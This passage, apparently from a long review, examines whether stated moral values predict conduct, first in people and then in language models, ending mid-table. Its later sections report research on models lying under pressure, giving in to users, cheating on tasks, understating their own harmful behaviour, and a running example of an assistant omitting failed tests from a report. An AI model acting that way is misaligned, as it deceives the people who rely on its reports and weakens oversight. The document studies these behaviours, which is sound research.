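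People's answers can help predict their conduct even if they behave worse on average than they say they would. If everyone gave exactly £5 less than they had promised, we could predict every gift perfectly. To test individual predictions, we need both answers and actions from the same people. In 2018, Dries Bostyn and two colleagues asked people to respond to hypothetical dilemmas and then gave them what seemed to be a real one. They could let five mice receive an electric shock or divert the shock to a single mouse. (No mouse received a shock.) People's answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice. Other participants only imagined the choice about the mice, and the share who said they would not divert the shock was about twice the share who did not divert it when the choice seemed real.

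People who choose to cause harm when the choice is real have not necessarily abandoned a rule against it. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of an influential theory of moral judgement, warns against inferring people's principles from their choices. Researchers routinely label the decision to intervene "utilitarian", as if the person had compared the numbers, and the decision to do nothing "deontological", as if she had followed a rule. But someone who diverts the shock might have counted the mice or just felt that she ought to do something.

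## Whether changing people's moral judgements changes their conduct

In the survey of ethicists, professors who thought eating mammals was bad were less likely to have eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal. This correlation doesn't show whether persuading other professors would change what they eat, since people who never much liked meat may find the arguments against it easier to accept. Sheeran and Webb (2016) make the general point in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that how well something predicts behaviour doesn't show how much changing it would change behaviour.

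Suppose Ruth's manager wants to know whether a seminar on honesty would make her testers' reports more honest. She should pick the participants at random, because the most honest testers may be the most likely to volunteer. She should also check that the seminar changes what they think about leaving out failed tests. If neither their views nor their reports change, she won't know whether persuading them would have made the reports more honest. And she should check the reports against the test results instead of asking the testers how honest they have been, because a tester who has just heard that omissions are deceptive has a new reason to deny making them. Even if the reports did improve, the testers might only have become more afraid of being caught.

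### Experiments that changed people's intentions

Most of the relevant experiments concern intentions, which are closer to action than moral judgements are. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 randomised experiments that had strengthened the treated group's intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both are normally distributed, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the control group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64 per cent.

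Prestwich (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, takes this to suggest that intentions control behaviour less than correlational studies had implied. But if the correlation of 0.53 that Sheeran found between intention and behaviour arose entirely because intentions cause behaviour, then raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should raise behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66, or about 0.35 standard deviations. The experiments found almost exactly that. On this reading, the effect on behaviour was modest mainly because the treatments didn't strengthen intentions very much.

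The agreement may be partly luck. The correlation and the experiments cover different sets of behaviours, and some treatments probably taught people how to act as well as strengthening their intentions. McDermott (2016) contrasts Webb and Sheeran's result with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which covered only physical activity. In those experiments, intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.15, whereas the same calculation predicts 0.24.

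Webb and Sheeran also found that changing an intention had less effect on behaviour when people lacked control over it, or when they did it often enough in the same circumstances for a habit to form. Ruth writes her summary every Friday from the same template. She could leave the seminar intending to be more open and still fill in the template as she always has.

Intending to do something is also different from judging that one ought to. Sheeran, Maki and colleagues come closer to studying judgement in *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, which analyses 193 experimental tests that changed people's attitudes, their sense of what others expect, or their confidence that they could act. In the version published in 2016, changing attitudes had an effect of about 0.48 standard deviations on intentions and 0.38 on behaviour. But all these experiments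 were about health, where a favourable attitude may be little more than the belief that something is good for you. Someone who becomes convinced that sunscreen works, for example, has a selfish reason to use it.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Experiments on moral teaching are much rarer. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities that directly addressed whether such teaching changes conduct. Together they suggested no overall effect, but he thought them too few to support a conclusion.

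*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) then reported a much larger experiment with 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week in 2017, about half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. Students in the meat groups had to read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms.

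About a week later, the researchers emailed the students an anonymous questionnaire, which 1,032 of them properly completed. They also obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students had made with their campus cards before and after the class. Two of the researchers, Cokelet and Singer, who both teach the ethics of eating meat, had expected students to buy less of it. The third, Schwitzgebel, had expected no detectable change because his surveys had found that ethicists behave much like other professors.

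The table gives the results, along with those of a follow-up published in 2023. It covers purchases of at least $4.99, since cheaper ones were mostly drinks and snacks.

| Group | Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 study, meat class | 43% after | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| 2020 study, charity class | 29% after | 51.6% | 51.9% |
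| 2023 study, meat class with film | 35% before, 51% after | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| 2023 study, meat class without film | 37% before, 56% after | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| 2023 study, students outside the courses | Not asked | 52.0% | 53.0% |

In the 2020 study, the class on meat reduced meat purchases by about an eighth, while the class on charity didn't change them. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues saw no sign that the effect faded over the several weeks their data covered.

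Students were not assigned to groups perfectly at random. In the spring, the researchers raised the enrolment limits of paired groups in small steps, which spread most students between them more or less by chance. They couldn't do this in the autumn. The instructors also chose their topic, and everyone who taught the meat class was vegetarian. But students couldn't have known in advance which groups would discuss meat, and the two sets of students had bought meat at the same rate before the classes.

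As a second measure, the students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. In each group, 10 per cent of those who used it bought a meal without meat. Only a third of students used their vouchers, so these results are compatible with an effect of up to about six percentage points in either direction. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she wanted the effect on purchases to be real but couldn't rule out some unknown difference between the groups.

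If the effect is real, it's hard to attribute all of it to changed verdicts. Relative to the charity class, the share of purchases containing meat fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical was 14 percentage points higher. If the class affected only the purchases of the students it won over, they would have had to cut their share of purchases with meat by an average of 6.6 ÷ 0.14, or about 47 percentage points. Starting from 52 per cent, they would nearly have given up meat on campus. But when the researchers checked the receipts of students who had bought little meat after the class, they found only one who seemed to have become a vegetarian. Most of the decline came from moderate reductions by many students.

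So the class probably also influenced students who would have given the same verdict without it. Some may already have thought that eating meat was wrong, and taken the class as an occasion to act on that view. Others may just have found ham less appealing. Many may also have become somewhat more doubtful about meat without moving from "disagree" to "agree". This last explanation would still give judgement a central role, but students' agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated at only −0.13 with the share of their later purchases that contained meat. Even their agreement that they planned to avoid such meat correlated at only −0.22.

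The charity class shows why researchers need to measure the change in judgement. Its students read Singer's argument that people should give to the poor instead of buying luxuries. Afterwards they were slightly less inclined than the meat students to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. If researchers had looked only at these students' spending and found no reduction, they might have concluded that moral judgements don't affect conduct, even though the class hadn't produced the intended judgement.

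### Argument, film or example?

Schwitzgebel suspected that the example of classmates and instructors had influenced his students most, followed by the film and then rational argument. His co-authors gave argument more credit. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a follow-up from autumn 2019 with 730 students. About half watched the film in class, while the others had a longer and less emotional discussion. This time, most of the instructors ate meat.

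Students who saw the film changed their opinions no more than those who didn't, but seem to have changed their purchases more. If that difference is real, the film affected conduct without affecting opinions, perhaps by making meat disgusting. But only 113 of the 730 students had usable card records, so the difference may be due to chance. Among students who didn't see the film, the fall was not statistically significant for purchases of at least $4.99, and was barely significant for all purchases, from 29.8 to 25.1 per cent.

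The instructors' diets made little difference to how much students' meat purchases fell. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of all purchases among students with vegetarian instructors, and from 28 to 23 per cent among the other students.

Classmates may have mattered more. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39 per cent did. The rate ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across groups, which suggests that students influenced each other. One instructor saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, and others then seemed more willing to join in. Since every group had the chance to pledge, we can't separate the effect of pledging from the effect of the teaching. The researchers also didn't randomly choose who took the courses, but compared the students with others whose student numbers were next to theirs.

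Even after the class, many students' purchases didn't match their opinions. Among those who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, 35 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 still contained meat, compared with 50 per cent among those who didn't agree.

### A talk on climate and health

The best evidence that such changes can last comes from an experiment reported in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023). The researchers followed 213 students at Occidental College in Los Angeles and randomly assigned ten economics classes to hear either a 50-minute talk on eating less meat or a talk on economic inequality. The talk on meat covered climate change for about 25 minutes and health for about 20, and students who heard it received a list of the plant-based meals in the college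 dining halls.

Over three years and more than 100,000 meals, the talk reduced the share of meals containing meat by 5.6 percentage points compared with the control group. The yearly estimates were 4.6, 6.4 and 9.7 points. Part of this increase reflects changes in which students were still at the college, since the effect was steadier among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, at 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points.

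There are some reasons for caution. In their summary of the first year's results, Schwitzgebel and his colleagues said that the treated students' meat purchases had drifted back to roughly their old level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, a briefing on the same data, describes an effect that weakened after the first semester but remained statistically significant. The study also had only ten classes, so one or two unusual ones could influence the result a good deal.

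The talk also appealed to students' self-interest. Jalil and his colleagues included health because they expected people who thought they needed meat to resist eating less of it. This was sensible if the aim was to reduce emissions, but some students may have eaten less meat for their health, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to a moral judgement.

*Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller British experiments. In Edinburgh, people watched a film about either the environmental costs of animal farming or renewable energy, then received a café voucher. Of the 22 who saw the farming film and used their vouchers in time, 73 per cent chose a meal without meat, compared with 29 per cent of the 17 in the control group. The Cambridge experiment involved 102 students and a formal dinner. About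 20 per cent of those who saw a film about animal farming chose the plant-based menu, and nobody in the control group did. Each experiment recorded only one free meal per participant, and the researchers had advertised the Edinburgh one as a study of sustainability. Hankins and colleagues also cite experiments in which teaching changed people's attitudes and eating intentions but not what they ate.

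### Why meat may be a favourable case

The three philosophers chose eating meat as their topic partly because they thought an effect would be easy to find. Students' opinions about eating meat varied and were probably not firmly fixed. Most philosophers who write about factory-farmed meat think it's better to eat less of it, so good arguments should all push students in the same direction. Students also choose what to eat several times a day and can easily tell whether a meal contains meat. As Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time* points out, the Occidental dining halls always offered plant-based meals at the same price as the others.

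A student who came to think that eating meat was wrong could recognise the choice when she faced it and act on her judgement without giving up much. Honesty at work is different. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues note that "avoid dishonesty" often leaves room for excuses, and that people don't always notice when they are deciding whether to be honest. Ruth has to see that leaving out two failed tests is deceptive, and she may lose her bonus if she includes them. If a good class reduces meat purchases by an eighth when the choice is easy to recognise and act on, we should probably expect less from a good seminar on honesty.

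Even among studies of meat consumption, these may have found unusually large effects. A 2025 meta-analysis by Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur combined randomised experiments that tried to reduce consumption of meat and other animal products and measured consumption at least a day later. The experiments covered about 87,000 people, and the average effect was only 0.07 standard deviations. On a standard conversion, the 2020 ethics class had an effect of about 0.14. But the meta-analysis included many kinds of intervention, so we can't infer that moral arguments in particular usually have such a small effect.

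### Moral reminders and honesty pledges

Some researchers have tried to make people more honest by reminding them of principles they already accept. In a 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, students wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. They then searched grids for pairs of numbers that added up to ten, with a chance to win money for each grid they solved. Some reported their own scores and got rid of their worksheets, so they could lie without being caught. In this group, students who had recalled the commandments claimed on average 1.45 fewer grids than those who had recalled books, and no more than students who couldn't cheat.

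The effect seems not to exist. In 2018 the psychologist Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published results from 25 laboratories that had repeated the experiment with a total of 5,786 people. In the main analysis, which used 19 of the laboratories, people who could cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after recalling the commandments. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out a reduction close to the original one.

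We can learn little about the effects of changing moral judgements from the failure of this particular reminder. Nobody tried to persuade the students that cheating was wrong, and most presumably thought so already. Reciting the commandments may also be a poor way to make someone think about cheating on number puzzles.

Signing a form before filling it in is a more direct reminder. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues, including Mazar and Ariely, reported that signing first made people more honest. In one laboratory experiment, 37 per cent of those who signed at the top overstated their earnings, compared with 79 per cent of those who signed at the bottom. They also described a field experiment in which customers of a car insurance company reported driving about 10 per cent more miles if they signed first. Customers pay more if they drive more, so the higher figures suggested more honest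 reports. Several government agencies changed their forms as a result.

In 2020 Ariella Kristal and colleagues, who included all the original authors, reported that they couldn't reproduce the finding. Signing first had no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 people, or when they closely repeated one of the laboratory experiments with 1,235 people. They also noticed that in the insurance data, the two groups' mileages had differed greatly before anyone signed, which random assignment should have prevented.

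The following year, the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. For example, about as many customers had supposedly driven 45,000 miles as 15,000, but none had driven more than 50,000, whereas real mileages cluster around a typical value and tail off gradually. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021. In 2023 Data Colada published evidence that someone had altered the data from one of the laboratory experiments.

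Kristal and her colleagues mainly tested whether moving a signature from the bottom of a form to the top helps. A promise that people have to think about might do more. In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues reported testing 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people, who played an online game in which they could earn more by under-reporting their income to a tax authority. Ten of the oaths increased honest reporting, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no clear effect. People played for small sums immediately after taking the oath, so we don't know whether it would still influence them a month later, or with a bonus at stake.

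### Planning what to do and when

People often fail to act on their intentions because they miss the chance to act or don't get started. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's remedy is an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". For example, Ruth could resolve, "If any test fails, I will put the number of failures in the first line of the summary."

The plan leaves her principle as it was, but makes it much easier to apply. She only has to notice that a test has failed, whereas without the plan she would have to judge on Friday whether the summary is misleading, and her bonus could sway that judgement. She also chooses her response before she knows the results, when she has less reason to look for an excuse. "If I'm about to deceive my manager, I will stop" would be a much worse plan, because she would have to recognise the deception before the plan could help.

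In a 2002 experiment by Sarah Milne and two colleagues, some students read material on heart disease and exercise. This strengthened their intentions to exercise, but only 35 per cent said they had exercised in the following week, compared with 38 per cent of a control group. Among students who read the same material and also planned when and where to exercise, 91 per cent said they had. These figures are self-reported, and the effect is too large to be typical, but the experiment shows how people can intend to do something and still lack a step that would lead them to do it.

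*Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. That is probably too high, since studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. A 2013 meta-analysis by Ariane Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues found a smaller effect of 0.31 on physical activity. A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome.

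Large field experiments suggest that simple prompts to plan have smaller effects than that. Katherine Milkman and colleagues invited a company's employees to write down the date and time they would get a flu vaccination at work. This raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points, from 33.1 per cent. Mariana Carrera and colleagues had 877 gym members plan their visits for the next two weeks, but the members went no more often than a control group. Planning may help less with things people have to do repeatedly, such as Ruth's weekly reports. But a failed test is a more noticeable cue than a time in a diary.

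### Which premise each intervention acts on

The five bridging premises help explain why these interventions had such different results. The table lists the premise that each intervention mainly acts on and what must already be true for it to work. Matching interventions to premises is partly guesswork, since few of the experiments measured the premises separately.

| Intervention | Premise it mainly acts on | What it takes for granted |
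|---|---|---|
| Class on the ethics of eating meat | Possession, and perhaps motivation if there is a film | The choice is easy to recognise and cheap to make |
| Talk on climate and health | Motivation, partly through self-interest | Other meals are available |
| Strengthening an intention | Priority | The person controls the behaviour and habit doesn't take over |
| Moral reminder, or signing first | Recognition | The person already holds the principle and cares about it |
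| Honesty oath | Priority | The person wants to keep her word |
| If–then plan | Recognition, persistence and the ability to get started | The person already wants to act and can specify the situation in advance |

An intervention that targets the wrong premise will do nothing, even if it works well elsewhere. For example, an if–then plan won't help Ruth if she knows the omission is deceptive but would rather have the bonus, because she can abandon the plan.

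## How well language models' stated values predict their choices

If an assistant says it values honesty, how much more confident should the manager be that it will report the two failed tests? Researchers call the measured mismatch between an agent's stated values and its choices the value–action gap. Comparing the two is much easier with language models than with people, because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation with no record of its earlier answers.

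Most studies of the gap between models' stated values and their choices have the same basic design. Researchers ask a model to state a value, for example by rating how far it agrees that honesty matters. In a separate conversation, they describe a situation that bears on the value and ask the model to choose what to do. They then score how often the choices fit the statements. The choice is usually between written options, such as "tell the manager about the failures" and "say only that testing is complete". Because the model picks an option without having to write the report itself, most of these studies are closer to the hypothetical dilemmas that psychologists give people than to observations of conduct.

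### Matching statements to choices

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, used this design in a benchmark called ValueActionLens. It covers 56 values, including honesty, loyalty and social power, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each value appears in 132 settings, which combine 12 countries with 11 topics such as work, health and religion. For each value and setting, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Seven models then rated their agreement with each value and separately chose between the two actions. In one case, set in the United States, a model endorsed loyalty but chose the action of publicly criticising members of one's own religious group whenever one disagrees with them.

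Shen and her colleagues describe the gap as substantial, but its size depends on how one counts. Their main score is

F1 = 2B / (2B + M),

where B is the number of cases in which the model rejects a value in both its statement and its choice, and M is the number of mismatches. The best model, GPT-4o mini, scored 0.56 and the worst, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. These scores look very poor partly because the formula gives no credit when a model endorses a value and acts on it, and 70 to 80 per cent of answers were endorsements. Random answers would score about 0.3. If we simply count mismatches, each model's choices conflicted with its statements in only 14 to 19 per cent of cases.

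That count overstates how well the models' stated values predict their choices. If a model endorses 80 per cent of values and picks the action that fits the value 80 per cent of the time, with no connection between the two, its statements and choices will still match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The models matched more often than this, so their statements did predict their choices, but much of the agreement would have occurred by chance.

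The total also combines two kinds of mismatch. In 1,385 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1,421 mismatches, the model rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. In 903 of Claude Sonnet 4's 1,106 mismatches, the model endorsed a value and then chose the action that went against it, which is the kind that should worry the manager. Some mismatches probably come from errors in the benchmark, since human annotators judged only 88 per cent of a sample of the actions to be correct.

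Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, tried to match statements and choices more closely. They wrote 1,225 pairs of questions and left out situations in which several principles conflict. In one pair, a model is asked whether children should learn to compete or to co-operate, and then, as a summer camp counsellor, to choose between an obstacle race and a team challenge. Twelve models gave matching answers to between 49 and 76 per cent of the pairs, and random answers would match half the time. If the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a firm view on some pairs and guessed on the rest, its score of 76 per cent means it had a firm view on about 52 per cent.

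GPT-4 Turbo did better on ethical questions, where 84 per cent of its answers matched. But these questions have generally accepted answers, and a model could learn to give them both when stating a value and when making a choice, without the stated value influencing the choice. A high score therefore doesn't show that both answers come from one principle.

Low scores are ambiguous too, because they can come from a model that has no settled values to act on as well as from one that fails to act on its values. Llama 2 7B, a base model with no assistant training, matched on only half the pairs. Xu and her colleagues found that base models tend to give both options similar probabilities, in statements and in choices, and concluded that these models lack strong beliefs. Their answers resemble the non-attitudes that Converse found among voters. In the assistant versions of the same models, the probabilities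 differed more between statements and choices, but on average the answers matched about as often. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how consistent current assistants are.

### Selecting a value and holding one

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same test in *Knowing But Not Doing*. Their dataset, VALACT-15K, is based on 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. Each post has five questions, and each question offers four actions that express different values from Schwartz's ten basic values. Ten models and 47 Americans answered these questions, or a sample of them, and also completed a standard 40-item questionnaire about their values.

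Questionnaire answers correlated with choices at 0.32 in language models and 0.41 in people, so both show a gap between stated values and choices. We can't conclude that people are more consistent, because each correlation compares two profiles of only ten values. By the usual formula, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.32 across ten points runs from −0.39 to 0.79.

The low correlation may also come from comparing general attitudes with specific acts, a mismatch that weakened many early studies of people. A model can rate concern for all humanity as very important and still rarely choose the action that expresses it, because that action is poor advice for, for example, someone who wants to pay off a credit card.

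The ten models made almost identical choices. The choices of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00, whereas correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Asking each model about its values would help a company very little in deciding which one to use, because the models would mostly choose the same actions whatever they said.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether models can tell which action expresses a value. In one version, they named a value and told four models to select the action that best fits it. The models were right 88.7 per cent of the time on average, close to the 91.3 per cent that human experts achieved on a sample. In the other version, they told the models to act as a person who strongly holds the value. Accuracy fell for all four models. It fell most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 3.9 percentage points on average and by 6.6 points when the value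 was achievement.

This test helps separate the recognition premise from the others. Models can usually identify the action that fits a named value, so the weak correlation between their questionnaire answers and their choices probably isn't mainly due to misunderstanding the values. But naming the value makes recognition much easier, and in ordinary work an assistant isn't told, for example, to look for dishonesty in its own test summary.

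Huang and colleagues interpret the fall in accuracy as reluctance to adopt the assigned role, but it could also result from good imitation. A person who cares greatly about achievement also cares about other things and won't always pick the most ambitious option. A model that imitates her well should therefore score below one that just looks for the option labelled "achievement". The researchers also assigned the values in the test, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model acts on values it states as its own.

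### Reasoning before acting

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether a model acts on its values more reliably if it thinks about them first. They used a framework called VALDI and 4,941 situations in which someone seeks advice. For each situation, a model first said whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote advice, once immediately and once after four steps of reasoning. Another model judged which values the advice supported.

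The table shows how well the stated values agree with the advice on 500 of these situations. The score is F1 averaged over the three possible stances, and random answers score about 0.30.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning slightly reduced agreement in three of the four models and slightly increased it in Gemini 3 Flash. Rakshit and her colleagues call reasoning "pseudo-deliberation" when it cites a value but leads to a reply that doesn't reflect it. They found that GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but expressed no view on them in its advice.

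A model can reasonably drop a value after considering it. Suppose the assistant reasons that a quick launch would help the manager's career but that she needs to know about the failed tests, and then reports them. VALDI would count achievement as a suppressed value, because it appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply. It would be more worrying if the reasoning mentioned honesty and the report left out the failures. The fall in agreement with stated values is better evidence that this happens, but the fall is small, and the judging model makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators less well than they agreed with each other.

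Rakshit and her colleagues also tried to close the gap by using other models as auditors. Having the auditors rewrite the final advice worked better than having them correct the reasoning. This suggests that people who rely on an assistant should check the advice itself, not just whether the reasoning sounds principled.

Reasoning had the opposite effect in a study of navigation. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. "Belief" here means what the model takes to be true about the grid, such as its own position, and not a moral belief. The researchers estimated these beliefs from the model's internal activity and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then defined the gap as

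R = maxₐ E[V(a)] − E[V(chosen move)],

where V(a) is the value of the position that move a leads to and E is the average over the positions the model might believe it is in. The gap is zero if the model makes the best move by its own lights. Over 3,194 decisions, it averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after reasoning.

Reasoning may help more in the grid because the task has a right answer that the model can work out step by step. A request for advice raises several legitimate considerations, and thinking longer can bring in more of them. But the estimates in the grid study are rough. Even when the model reasoned first, the inferred values predicted only 45 per cent of moves in new cases, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions.

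The study's most relevant finding for honesty is that a model can have the right information and not use it. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and moved into the wall anyway. An assistant might similarly send a summary that it would call misleading if asked.

### How much the questions matter

Before concluding that a model fails to act on its values, we have to check that the questions measured those values properly. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that the apparent gap between models' stated values and their choices changed greatly depending on which answers the models were allowed to give. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by asking 24 models to compare them in pairs. They then ranked the same values by how often the models' choices favored each one across 3,000 dilemmas.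 Identical rankings would have a correlation of 1.

When the models had to choose one side every time, the correlations between their stated values and their choices varied widely, and the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and excluded those answers. The correlations rose markedly, to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. This is like offering "don't know" in a survey, since a model with no general preference between truthfulness and privacy no longer has to pick one.

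Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect, and many correlations fell to around zero or below. Many models now declined to take sides in most of the dilemmas, which left too few choices for ranking the values and made the comparison uninformative. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models acted against their values.

So we shouldn't take 0.2, 0.7 or zero as the true correlation. The figure of 0.7 also excludes comparisons on which the models gave neutral answers. Every model gave neutral answers to at least 48 per cent of the abstract comparisons, and some to nearly all. Asking such a model which of two values it puts first will often give no prediction of its choices.

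It isn't obvious which version is closest to an assistant's work. The forced choice is realistic in that an assistant writing the summary can't answer "depends", since it must either include the two failures or leave them out. But a working assistant can also do things the forced choice excludes, such as asking the manager how much detail she wants.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking of its values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices fit the ranking less well, and the fit worsened for every Claude model tested. In an earlier experiment by Andy Liu and colleagues, however, giving models a detailed order of values improved the fit with a target ranking by 14 per cent, as Nottingham reports in *Lit review stated vs revealed preferences*. The number of values may explain the difference, because Liu's method improved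 the fit by about 23 per cent with three values but only about 4 per cent with six.

Even the order of the options can strongly affect the results. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a task about autonomy in which Claude Opus 5.5 could choose a gamble or a sure outcome. The researchers received refusals on 89 per cent of calls when the gamble came first and on 1 per cent when the sure outcome did. They couldn't find out why, because the safety filter gives no reasons. Testing only one order could have led to a wrong conclusion about how willing the model is to make such decisions.

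### Do models know how they behave?

The benchmarks so far measure models' stated values. We could instead ask the assistant how often it would leave failed tests out of a report. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how accurate such answers are. They used nine existing evaluations, covering behaviors including demographic bias, giving in to users, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. The study's twelve model entries are six small or medium-sized models and two versions each, with and without reasoning, of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

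Each evaluation measures how often a model does something in different situations. For example, one uses factual questions in many subjects to measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged. The model also predicts that rate for each subject. Blandfort and Pawar then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A high correlation means the model predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero.

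The table gives the average correlation over all nine evaluations and, separately, the correlation for MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure.

| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Lying under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Its answer about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.20 |
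| Its answer about AI agents in general, shown the items | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the items | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.73 |

When the models had only a description of the situations, their predictions about themselves were nearly useless, partly because some models gave the same answer every time. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject. Asking which of two situations was more likely to cause the behaviour worked better, with an average correlation of 0.22, perhaps because a model can answer this without saying how often it would misbehave.

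Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24. This doesn't by itself show that models know their own tendencies, because when Blandfort and Pawar asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the answers predicted each model's behaviour just as well. The correlation was 0.28, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Other models' answers about themselves were better predictors still, on average.

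These control questions matter because the possession premise requires that the assistant holds the principle and doesn't merely profess it. Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that it would almost always report failed tests, but a little less often when a manager seems impatient. It may have a commitment to honesty that it can describe, or it may be describing how AI assistants usually behave, which it learned from its training text. If it gives the same answer about assistants in general, and other assistants' answers predict its behavior equally well, we learn little from its answer that we couldn't have learned by asking another assistant.

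Further comparisons support this reading. Each model's predictions correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). When the researchers gave models a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour, while those of Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. If a model had seen the test items, its answers about itself still added a little information after allowing for how other models behave (a partial correlation of 0.12, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.20), but even this could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

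These results don't show that models lack principles. An assistant could be firmly committed to honesty and still, like many honest people, be unable to say where it is most likely to be dishonest. And if every assistant held the principle, answers about assistants in general would be right about each of them. But the controls show that a model's account of itself is weak evidence of which principles it holds. A developer therefore can't rely on asking a particular assistant whether it has failed to acquire a principle that the others have.

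In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also understated their measured rates of harmful behaviour. So if an assistant says it would leave out failed tests 5 per cent of the time, the manager might learn more by asking how often AI assistants would do it. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted in advance that models would understate such behaviour, but they added the comparison between the two questions after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating.

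The study has other limits. For long tasks with tools, the models saw only the opening situation, which makes prediction hard for anyone. Correlation also can't measure how well a model predicts its own behavior if that behavior never varies, so the researchers had to exclude some frontier models from some evaluations. On the four evaluations that allow a fair comparison, frontier models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than smaller models', though the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

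### When stated preferences do predict choices

Some studies have found that models' statements predict their behavior very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five frontier models pairs drawn from 72 entities and asked which they preferred. In separate conversations, they tested whether these preferences affected how the models helped users, without telling the models to act on them.

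| Behaviour | Relation to stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
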